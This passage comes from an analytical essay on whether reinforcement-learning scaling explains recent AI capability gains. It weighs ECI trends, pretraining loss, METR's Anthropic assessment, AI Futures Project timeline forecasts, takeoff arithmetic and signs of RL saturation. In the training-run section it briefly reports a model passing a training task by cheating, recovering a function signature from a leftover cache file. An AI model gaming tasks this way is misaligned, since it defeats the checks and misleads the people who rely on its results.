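so software progress becomes almost twice as fast. With 50% more researchers it becomes 2.3 times as fast. This probably proves too much, because compute was growing quickly in earlier years too and the pace of progress didn't double every year. Discoveries presumably get harder to make as the easy ones run out. But it shows why we can't credit AI with everything that the growth in training compute fails to explain. Two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring as a major factor, according to dprkay.

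For comparison, OpenAI's reports on research acceleration, discussed earlier, show that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. OpenAI's researchers also began using agents much more. dprkay reads from OpenAI's chart that spending on tokens doubled between 10 July and 15 August, reaching $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. That figure probably reflects customer prices, and OpenAI's own cost could be a tenth of it.

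OpenAI's record gives little support to the idea that AI assistance explains most of the gains already made. If heavy use of agents quickly doubled the pace of research, OpenAI should have sped up too. It gained 6.5 points on AECI in the four months between o1 and o3, then 27 points in the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a slightly slower pace of about 17 points a year. The comparison is too coarse to rule out a recent acceleration, and much of the effect of agents used in August may appear only in the models of 2027.

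### Did large-scale RL reach Anthropic late?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the AI writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. The ECI frontier began rising about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because OpenAI sped up. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that "the large-scale reasoning RL speedup" caused both changes and that Anthropic reached it later.

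This would make METR's finding much less mysterious. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough to cause it. A similar change in a competitor's trend a year later probably doesn't need a new explanation.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough test. The table shows how many ECI points each company's best model gained per year. The periods begin and end with major releases, so they differ slightly between companies.

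| | From 2023 to the second half of 2024 | From then to August 2025 | From August 2025 to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 21 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 13 | 21 |

OpenAI's pace changed in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025, as nostalgebraist says. OpenAI's change looks much larger than a doubling, but this is partly because its 2023 starting point, GPT-4, is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130.

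The table supports nostalgebraist less once we separate the initial jump to reasoning models from the trend that followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 7.5 points above its predecessor. The two models have equal losses, so the gain came after pretraining, and Anthropic had therefore already had one large gain from RL. From then until August 2025, Anthropic's scores rose by only 6 points a year, while OpenAI's rose by 11 a year between o1 and GPT-5. Both companies then sped up, OpenAI to 17 points a year and Anthropic to 21. OpenAI's speedup could be noise, but it is a reason to doubt that Anthropic alone was catching up.

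The estimate for Anthropic also depends on Claude Fable 5, which belongs to its family of larger models. If we compare only Opus models, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5, the pace since August 2025 is 18 points a year instead of 21. That removes a good part of the speed-up, which suggests that larger or better base models contributed to it.

The fall in loss supports the same conclusion. The loss of Anthropic's models fell by 0.029 in the 14 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, after taking almost two years to fall by 0.034 from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Late RL can't explain a better base model, but it could still be the main reason that scores began to rise faster in late 2025, before the models with the lowest losses came out. The loss of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, would be a good test, since a loss near 0.279 would favour RL as the explanation and one near 0.250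 would favour pretraining.

nostalgebraist's proposal has the most direct consequences for the RL runway. If RL arrived late at Anthropic, its fast progress was the same temporary phase that OpenAI had entered a year earlier, and RL compute would soon become expensive to multiply there too. dprkay thinks RL's share of Anthropic's training compute may already be so high that it can't double again. In that case, the gains of 2026 would be evidence that RL works very well while it is cheap to scale, which the forecasters of a slowdown never denied.

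I think nostalgebraist is right about what started Anthropic's speed-up, and that better pretraining drove much of what followed, with AI assistance mattering more towards the end of the year.

### How the causes mix

These explanations can overlap. AI assistance contributes by improving other inputs, such as the pretraining method or the supply of RL tasks. METR could be right that AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research even if all the additional gains came from pretraining. And the agents that help with research got much of their skill from RL, so RL may be improving pretraining indirectly.

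RL can also improve pretraining more directly. Suppose a developer uses RL to train a model that solves difficult programming problems, has it write millions of solutions, and adds the correct ones to the pretraining data for its next model. The new base model predicts code better, so its loss is lower. It also starts RL with skills that the old base model had to learn during RL. Someone comparing the base models by loss would attribute the whole improvement to pretraining, although much of it came from the earlier RL compute.

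A model can also learn from another model of the same generation. Nesov and dprkay both suspect that Opus models learned from Mythos, which would partly explain why Opus improved so quickly in 2026.

Gains from pretraining can also be credited to RL. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that a developer facing a limit on pretraining loss could move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. This would make the base model look worse than it is and the RL stage look better. Even without a limit, choices such as how quickly to lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining can change the loss without changing how good the model is after RL.

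### What developers could publish

Developers could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by applying their 2025 post-training to a 2026 base model, and their 2026 post-training to a 2025 base model. The scores below are invented.

| | 2025 post-training | 2026 post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 base model | 150 | 158 |
| 2026 base model | 156 | 170 |

The total gain is 20 points. The new base model alone adds 6 and the new post-training alone adds 8, while the remaining 6 appear only when the developer combines them. There is no correct way to divide those last 6 points between the two, but the experiment would measure how large they are. Work after pretraining would clearly still be improving models if the new post-training added 8 points to the old base model. If it added only 1, an RL slowdown could be well under way no matter how fast the newest model was improving.

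To tell whether RL compute produced the gain, outsiders would also need to know how much each version used and how it scored at fixed numbers of output tokens. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a better method or longer thinking for the effect of more compute. For pretraining, Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP. That would show whether OpenAI improved its base models by training larger ones or by finding better methods, and so whether it can repeat the improvement cheaply.

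A shared dataset would also help, with loss measured per byte of text so that the choice of tokenizer doesn't matter. Companies could keep the dataset private and let an outside evaluator run the test.

Anthropic has proposed publishing the share of its R&D that AI performs and how it allocates compute. The compute figures would be most useful for this question if they separated pretraining, RL and experiments. The share of work led by AI is harder to interpret, because AI could lead a quarter of all projects without making the company's models improve any faster, particularly if researchers would otherwise have skipped those projects.

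Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle, as METR's redacted assessment shows. But both companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to employees'. Such an evaluator could check the swapped models and publish four scores without revealing how the company trained the models.

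## How much do forecasts of advanced AI depend on this?

Forecasts of advanced AI have tended to follow the apparent pace of progress in reasoning models. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes how forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon became more common after OpenAI's first reasoning models, met scepticism during 2025 and returned in early 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which is typical of the sceptical phase, argued that AI would probably need a trend-breaking advance to automate all AI research before 2028.

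How long RL can keep scaling affects forecast dates for advanced AI because it helps determine how steeply forecasters extend capability trends. It also affects whether AI becomes good enough to speed up its own development before those trends slow.

### From a slope to a date

Take a score of 200 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as an arbitrary marker. It is 26 points above the 174 that Bogaart and colleagues reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At Epoch AI's rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones, the wait is

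26 / 14 ≈ 1.9 years, or 26 / 6 ≈ 4.3 years

The marker falls in autumn 2028 at the fast rate and in early 2031 at the slow rate. If progress continues at the fast rate for one more year and then drops to the slow rate, the first year covers 14 points and the remaining 12 take two more years, so the marker falls in late 2029.

| Marker | 14 points a year throughout | One more year at 14, then 6 | 6 points a year from now on |
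|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 200 | 1.9 years | 3.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 220 | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.7 years |

Nobody knows which score corresponds to which milestone. A company might be able to replace its researchers with a model that scores 190, or it might still need them when models score 220. At the slow rate, scores would take five years to rise from 190 to 220, which is longer than the gap between the dates when the two rates reach 200.

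The slopes are uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 and got about 8 points a year before and 15 after. The same 26 points would take 3.3 years at the slower rate and 1.7 at the faster one. A drop all the way to 6 points a year looks pessimistic now that base models are improving again. If the frontier kept up its 2026 pace of roughly 20 points a year, it would reach 200 in 1.3 years.

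All of these figures leave out AI's effect on its own development. Suppose that AI does most of the research once a model reaches 185, and that progress then runs at 40 points a year, however slowly RL compute is growing. (Both numbers are invented.) If progress before that point is 14 points a year, the frontier reaches 185 in about nine months and 200 in about 14 months. If it is 6 points a year, the frontier reaches 185 in 22 months and 200 in about 26 months.

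In this example, a fast phase that lasts one more year has the same effect as one that lasts ten, because AI takes over the research before either ends. If the fast phase ends after six months, the frontier reaches 200 about four and a half months later than it otherwise would. So someone who expects AI to take over research soon needs to know whether fast progress will last another year, and can mostly ignore what would happen to RL in 2030.

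### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines both effects in one calculation. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The model forecasts several milestones, two of which matter most here. An Automated Coder can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste, making all human researchers obsolete.

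The forecaster starts from METR's time horizons, guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and extends the trend to estimate how much effective compute that would take. The model projects a company's compute and research staff, calculates how quickly they improve its software, and multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and gets better at research, which speeds up software progress. The group runs the model many times with different parameter values to get a spread of dates.

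That chain doesn't include RL separately, so an end to fast RL growth would appear partly as slower growth in training compute, but mainly as a longer doubling time for time horizons. The supply of RL tasks isn't separate either, because the model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, thought that modelling data properly would probably lengthen timelines a bit. He moved the model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for that reason but mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model.

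The table shows how much several assumptions moved the dates. The first two rows use the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters. The other rows use Lifland's, and explain part of the difference between the new model's forecasts for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder and those of the model behind *AI 2027*.

| Assumption | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Each doubling of the time horizon is as hard as the last, instead of getting easier | 5 years later, in 2034 |
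| The same, but horizons double every four months, as in the RL era | 2030 |
| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year later |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years later |

The first two rows come closest to showing how much the forecast depends on the RL-era trend lasting. Assuming doublings don't get easier, the date is 2030 if that trend lasts and 2034 on Kokotajlo's usual, slower estimate. Kokotajlo cautioned that a different doubling time might also change how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, so the four-year difference is only a rough guide.

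The one-year shift from compute and staff is small by comparison, but it doesn't show what would happen if scaling up RL stopped improving models. It reflects a modest revision to how fast the leading company's total resources grow, whereas the end of the RL scale-up could slow progress even if total compute kept growing at the same rate.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, as the RL scale-up ended. He found it very plausible that scaling RL had caused the faster progress since 2024. If so, once RL took up most of training compute, progress should return towards its long-run average, "starting about now".

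Three months later, the group's forecasts moved earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Because new models had stayed on the fast trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

That is a much smaller change than the four years in the table, even though it had other causes. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon required for an Automated Coder, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. His forecast was less sensitive to the doubling time because he already expected each doubling to be easier than the last. Forecasters who extend an exponential trend therefore depend more on how long RL scaling can keep progress fast than those who already expect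 doubling times to shrink.

By August the group trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the target: AI revenue and coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. For uplift, they extrapolate the quantity (uplift − 1), so if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, one doubling takes them to 2 times and the next to 3 times. These measures are closer to what the forecast is about than a score on software tasks, but outsiders have far less data on them. The forecast dates became only slightly earlier in this update.

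### The November update

The forecasts then moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

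Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, discussed in the previous section, in which METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the doubling in pace. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is what we get by splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

That would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Until then, the scenario had looked too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

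They also estimated the date in several simpler ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's reported automation of research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
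| Keep only runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on evidence from the same few months at Anthropic. The full model's estimate also becomes later if its runs must match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

A more basic problem is that the 1.7 itself may be wrong. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, which is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace doubled but AI caused only 20% of that doubling, AI multiplied the pace by just 1.15.

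If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up because it scaled RL later than OpenAI did, part of the recent pace is temporary, and every method that extrapolates from that pace gives a date that is too early. The forecast depends on the pace holding for about another year.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that post-training (RL and related training) could turn today's base models into a Superhuman AI Researcher relatively efficiently. They do not estimate how much RL this would take, and say it is unclear how far post-training can go without better base models.

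Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was more cautious in September, before METR's assessment came out. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Denain said OpenAI and Anthropic had not published very strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. Denain was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling every month. That suggests they find the agents valuable, but some of the growth could come from researchers switching from ChatGPT, which the spending chart didn't count.

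### Why Patel changed sides

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The two reasons were published evidence of faster research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had objected that AI was automating proofs without showing much ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

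Patel argues that AI research should suit such systems even better than mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a training method works. Much of the work is trying many combinations of existing ideas. Patel cites a claim by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

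The analogy is weaker for checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but a company may need a large training run to find out whether an RL method works. In Owen and Bye's test, described earlier, models with a fixed compute budget also failed to match a recent human method. That makes me less confident than Patel that the speed of progress in mathematics will carry over, although the test covered only one research problem.

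### Those who expect a longer wait

Ord argued that timelines should be longer because returns to RL were poor and pretraining had stalled. The fall in pretraining loss during 2026 weakens the second premise. He gave no date, so we can't say how many years his argument should have added.

The cost of longer thinking, which Ord also stressed, could still delay AI's practical effects. Suppose AI can first do a researcher's job in 2028, but at 100 times the cost of a person. If that cost falls five- to tenfold a year, AI will match the person's cost two to three years later. Forecasts that sound contradictory may differ only in whether they require AI to be affordable. The Automated Coder, for example, has to be reasonably efficient.

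Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil traces the disagreement with Kokotajlo to the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could use a fixed stock of chips and data ever more efficiently, in a feedback loop strong enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the chance of this within three years is 10–20%, while Kokotajlo thinks it is over 50%.

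Despite having a long timeline, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The timeline is long because Erdil doubts that better software can substitute for more compute and data. On that view, slower compute growth matters for many years, but one year more or less of fast RL scaling would barely change a date as far off as 2040.

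The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, within a cost limit, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

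That is a much harder test than replacing AI researchers, since a single occupation that AI can't take over is enough to fail it. The question also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first exists. The date assumes that they will agree before 2100. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment and the mathematics results that changed Patel's mind.

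Recent forecasting records give some reason to expect earlier dates than the panel's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. But forecasters who underestimated 18 months of progress on benchmarks aren't necessarily wrong about the next 24 years, especially about occupations with few verifiable tasks.

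### What happens once AI does the research

Forecasters disagree about how fast progress would be during takeoff, the period after AI takes over AI research. A company could use thousands of AIs as researchers, but they would share its chips, and large RL runs take time. Suppose one round of research takes 20 days, with 10 for thinking and coding and 10 for an RL run. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the round takes 11 days, so research is only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant thinking and coding would only double its speed.

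Small experiments would finish sooner, but the value of some improvements only becomes clear at large scale. Long tasks add to the delay, because a model has to finish an attempt before the company can score it. An RL stage limited by compute would therefore slow a takeoff even if AI researchers had plenty of good ideas.

Better research taste is one way around this, since a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips. The AI Futures Project asks whether improvements in taste alone could make progress feed on itself. Let b be the time that each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes, as a fraction of the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes six months, then ten doublings take

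6 × (1 − b¹⁰) / (1 − b) months

That is about 19 months if b is 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* model, and 13 years if b is 1.2, the median in the newer model. Taste alone therefore doesn't cause an explosion in the median case, although b was below 1 in 38% of the December 2025 simulations. Progress in the full model is faster than in this calculation because the model also includes growing compute and better coding.

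AI labour might also let algorithms improve without waiting for more compute. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of it to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. AI workers could build and check RL environments, which takes a lot of skilled work, and make RL more efficient. By the earlier estimate, a 19-fold increase in labour would restore the early pace of RL scaling. Thousands of AIs doing research might supply that increase, if there were enough chips to run them and RL had not reached a ceiling.

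If research is automated later, takeoff could also be faster, because the AI researchers would have more compute. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a four-year delay gives them about 40 times as much. Kokotajlo raised this possibility in December 2025, although in the group's model early automation tends to go with fast takeoff.

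## Which signs would show that RL scaling is running out?

The earliest forecasts of advanced AI require only about another year of rapid progress to come true, so it matters how soon anyone would notice if RL stopped producing it. People who say that RL is "saturating" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other two.

Compute saturation means RL compute no longer grows faster than total training compute. To detect it, we need to know how much compute each training stage uses. Falling returns means each tenfold increase in RL compute adds less capability than the last, so we need test scores as well as compute figures. Narrowing means models keep improving at the kinds of tasks they trained on but stop improving at others. We can detect this only with tests of work that developers haven't trained models to do.

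Most leading developers have probably already reached something close to compute saturation, yet scores rose faster in 2026. News that a company's RL compute is growing only as fast as its budget is therefore a poor reason to expect slow progress. Falling returns would be a better reason, and narrowing would matter most for forecasts about whole jobs.

### Six indicators, earliest first

| Indicator | Who can see it | Reading that suggests saturation |
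|---|---|---|
| Share of training tasks that still teach the model something | The developer, during a run | The share falls, and harder tasks don't restore it |
| Bend of the training curve | The developer, during a run | Each doubling of RL compute adds less, on a test with room to improve |
| Price per environment | Buyers, sellers and sometimes the press | Prices and sales volumes fall together |
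| Split of new compute between stages | The developer, and outsiders if it publishes the figures | RL gets a smaller share of the added compute than it had of the old total |
| Score at a fixed token budget | Anyone who can run both models | The newer model does no better with equal tokens |
| Gain between models on the same base | Anyone, if the developer names the base | Gains shrink although RL compute grows as much as before |

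A developer can check the top two signs every day. It buys tasks and divides up its compute months before it releases a model, but outsiders may hear about those decisions late or never. Outsiders can compare scores at equal token counts on the day a model comes out. A shrinking gain on the same base model is the last sign to appear, because it takes three models to show it.

### Inside a training run

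During RL, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, which left it little to learn from them. Cursor responded by selecting and creating harder tasks throughout the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

Suppose 80% of a developer's tasks are useful at first, and it uses as much compute to generate attempts as to update the parameters. If the useful share falls to 20%, it has to generate four times as many attempts to get each useful one. The total compute per useful attempt then rises from 2 units to 5, or 2.5 times, which cancels about eight months of growth in RL compute if that compute quadruples each year.

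A falling share of useful tasks may only mean that the developer needs harder tasks. A high share can also be misleading if the model passes by cheating. For example, Composer 2.5 was given the task of rebuilding a deleted feature and recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file. No leading developer publishes its share.

The training curve is a later sign, because the bend in an S-shaped curve becomes clear only after the model has made more than half of its possible gain. The bend may also come from a faulty recipe or from tasks that have become too easy. If the score starts climbing again when the developer changes either one, RL itself hasn't reached its limit. The latest public curve with usable numbers, Xiaomi's from October 2026, was still rising. No such curve is public for the leading models.

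### Prices and budgets

Prices for environments could rise because good tasks are getting scarce, or because developers are spending more compute on each task and so have reason to pay more for it. If only prices fell, suppliers might have become more efficient. If prices and sales volumes both fell, it would probably be because developers wanted fewer tasks, though they might just be making more of their own, as Cursor does.

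No consistent series of prices exists. In November 2026, 虎嗅网 reported quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for some records of users' actions, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work. We can't compare these prices with the $200 to $2,000 that developers were paying for an RL task, because the records are a different product.

Sales figures up to mid-2026 show no fall in demand. Mercor told investors it expected annualised revenue to rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to 茄子. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A supplier would struggle to raise both revenue and margin if its customers were losing interest, but the revenue forecast was part of a pitch for funding.

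The useful measure of how compute is split is RL's share of the compute a developer adds from one model to the next. Suppose one model took 100 units of compute, 20 of them for RL, and its successor takes 400. RL compute quadruples, as the total does, if RL gets 60 of the 300 added units, and grows tenfold if it gets 180.

Outsiders can follow total compute fairly well through spending estimates such as those in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but RL's share is much harder to find, and no leading developer has published how it divides new compute. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team spent about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and that Google had probably spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They thought Google's share had risen for Gemini 3 but was still small compared with other labs' shares. If so, these two companies could still multiply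 RL cheaply, while OpenAI perhaps no longer could.

The split of compute between pretraining and RL can change for reasons unrelated to returns. A developer that trains a new base model will temporarily spend a smaller share of its compute on RL. A legal or voluntary limit on pretraining would increase RL's share. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's concern that such a limit would give labs an incentive to get more out of RL.

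### Gains on the same base model

The table uses Epoch AI's data on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kourabi and Patel report that the OpenAI models share a base. For the Chinese models, only the names suggest a shared base.

| Older and newer model | Months apart | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | 4 | 4.4 |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 | 2 | 4.7 |
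| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April and August 2026 versions | 4 | 5.9 |

The most recent pair has the largest gain, which is some evidence against falling returns, at least at DeepSeek. The 1.2-point drop between the two GLM gains is within the margin of error, because each score is uncertain by about two points either way. We also don't know how much RL compute any of these developers added. DeepSeek's 5.9-point gain might have come from ten times as much RL, or from a better method with hardly any extra compute.

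The ECI also can't separate better thinking from longer thinking, because Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across its thinking-effort settings. A new model can therefore gain several points by thinking for longer, even if it is no better with the same amount of thinking.

### How many more tokens does the older model need?

Comparing models at equal numbers of tokens avoids that problem. The result is easiest to interpret as a token ratio, the number of times more tokens the older model needs to match the newer one:

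token ratio = 2^(gap at equal tokens / points gained per doubling of tokens)

Composer 2 and 2.5 come close to a published example, since Cursor built both on Kimi K2.5. On CursorBench, the company's own coding test, Composer 2 scores 52.2% and Composer 2.5 scores 63.2%. Composer 2 costs roughly $1 a task and Composer 2.5 slightly less, according to the website Build Fast with AI's reading of Cursor's chart. If the two models' tokens cost the same, they used a similar number of tokens per task.

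Cursor gives no scores for Composer 2 at higher budgets, so we have to borrow the slope from other models on the same chart. GPT-5.5 rises from 59.2% at about $2 a task to 64.3% at about $4. Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 61.6% at about $7 to 64.8% at about $11. Both gain around 5 points each time the cost doubles, which gives

token ratio = 2^(11 / 5) ≈ 4.6

Composer 2 would need about 4.6 times as many tokens to match its successor. If its own slope were 4 points per doubling of tokens, the ratio would be 6.7, and if it were 7 points, the ratio would be 3. Composer 2's score might also level off before reaching 63.2%, in which case no number of tokens would be enough. The ratio also includes the effects of anything Cursor changed besides RL, including any continued pretraining.

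If the ratio for later pairs fell to 1.5, the newer model would be only 3 points better with equal tokens, and at 1.1 it would be less than one point better. A ratio near 1 would mean that more RL had almost stopped making each token more useful. The developer might still reach higher scores by teaching the model to work for longer, but users would pay for the extra tokens on every task. A ratio near 1 would be strong evidence of falling returns if the developer had used ten times as much RL for the newer model, but no surprise if it had added only a tenth more.

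Other published measurements are old. Ord found ratios of about three both from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5. Epoch AI compared o4-mini with GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath and found a ratio of 8.6, but nobody has shown that those two models share a base model. No public series covers late 2026, although outsiders with enough money could produce one.

Token ratios can mislead in both directions. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and shorter reasoning raises the ratio even if the model can't solve any new problems. A test at one fixed budget can also miss gains from what Tillman calls compute extrapolation. If a model beats its predecessor only above a million tokens, a test that stops at 100,000 will show no gain. Comparing performance across the whole range of token budgets is safer.

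### Do the gains still reach new work?

Composer's scores allow a small check for narrowing. Between the two versions, the odds of success rose 1.6-fold on CursorBench, the company's own test, and 1.4-fold on each of two public coding tests, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Multilingual. The gain was only slightly larger on the company's test. But all three tests are about code, so they can't show whether the model improved at anything else.

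Most occupations have no public benchmark to check against. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched prompts from 29 benchmarks to official lists of what people do in each occupation. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five prompts. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits from finding gaps, and it counted only public agentic benchmarks that models hadn't already mastered. Even so, narrowing could begin in most of the economy without showing up on any public test.

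Publishing more tests would help only for a while, because developers can build training tasks that resemble them. A lasting indicator would need private tests in many fields, with separate results for fields where the developer used RL and fields where it didn't. No such series of results is public. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's record of how often agents finish real research tasks, a rate that was still rising in October 2026.

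### False alarms and false comfort

Benchmark scores flatten when no problems remain that a model can still get right, which can happen far below 100% if many problems are faulty. Epoch AI says 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath had errors, and it now rescales the scores. A perfect model that missed every faulty problem would have an unadjusted score of 57% on those tiers.

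Safety delays can also look like saturation. Suppose the best models improve by 14 points a year, and companies start holding each one back for three extra months. Outsiders see only nine months of progress that year, or 10.5 points. The following year they see 14 again, so progress looks permanently slower only if the delay keeps growing. The gap between internal and public models helps identify such delays. In November 2026, Anthropic's internal model was about 7 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the company's own index. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's next internal model also had a better pretraining loss than its public ones.

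Developers also release smaller models to cut costs, so a new model that scores no higher than an older one doesn't necessarily show that progress has stopped. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156.2 on the ECI in July 2026, the same as GPT-5.3 Codex in February, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on the same day as Luna, scored 161.1.

A new base model creates the opposite problem, because it can raise scores even when RL adds very little. Comparing models with similar pretraining losses helps avoid this. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, and GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher. About 14 of those points could be the one-off gain from becoming a reasoning model, if that gain was as large as the one from GPT-4o to o1. That would leave roughly 7 points for 14 months of later improvements, including longer thinking, so OpenAI's gains after pretraining may have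 been slower than its headline scores suggest.

One company's progress can also hide another's slowdown, since different companies have led the frontier at different times, as nostalgebraist observes. If OpenAI had released nothing after GPT-5.1, the record ECI score in late April 2026 would have been about 6 points lower. By 9 June it would have been the same as the actual record, because Claude Fable 5 had set a new high.
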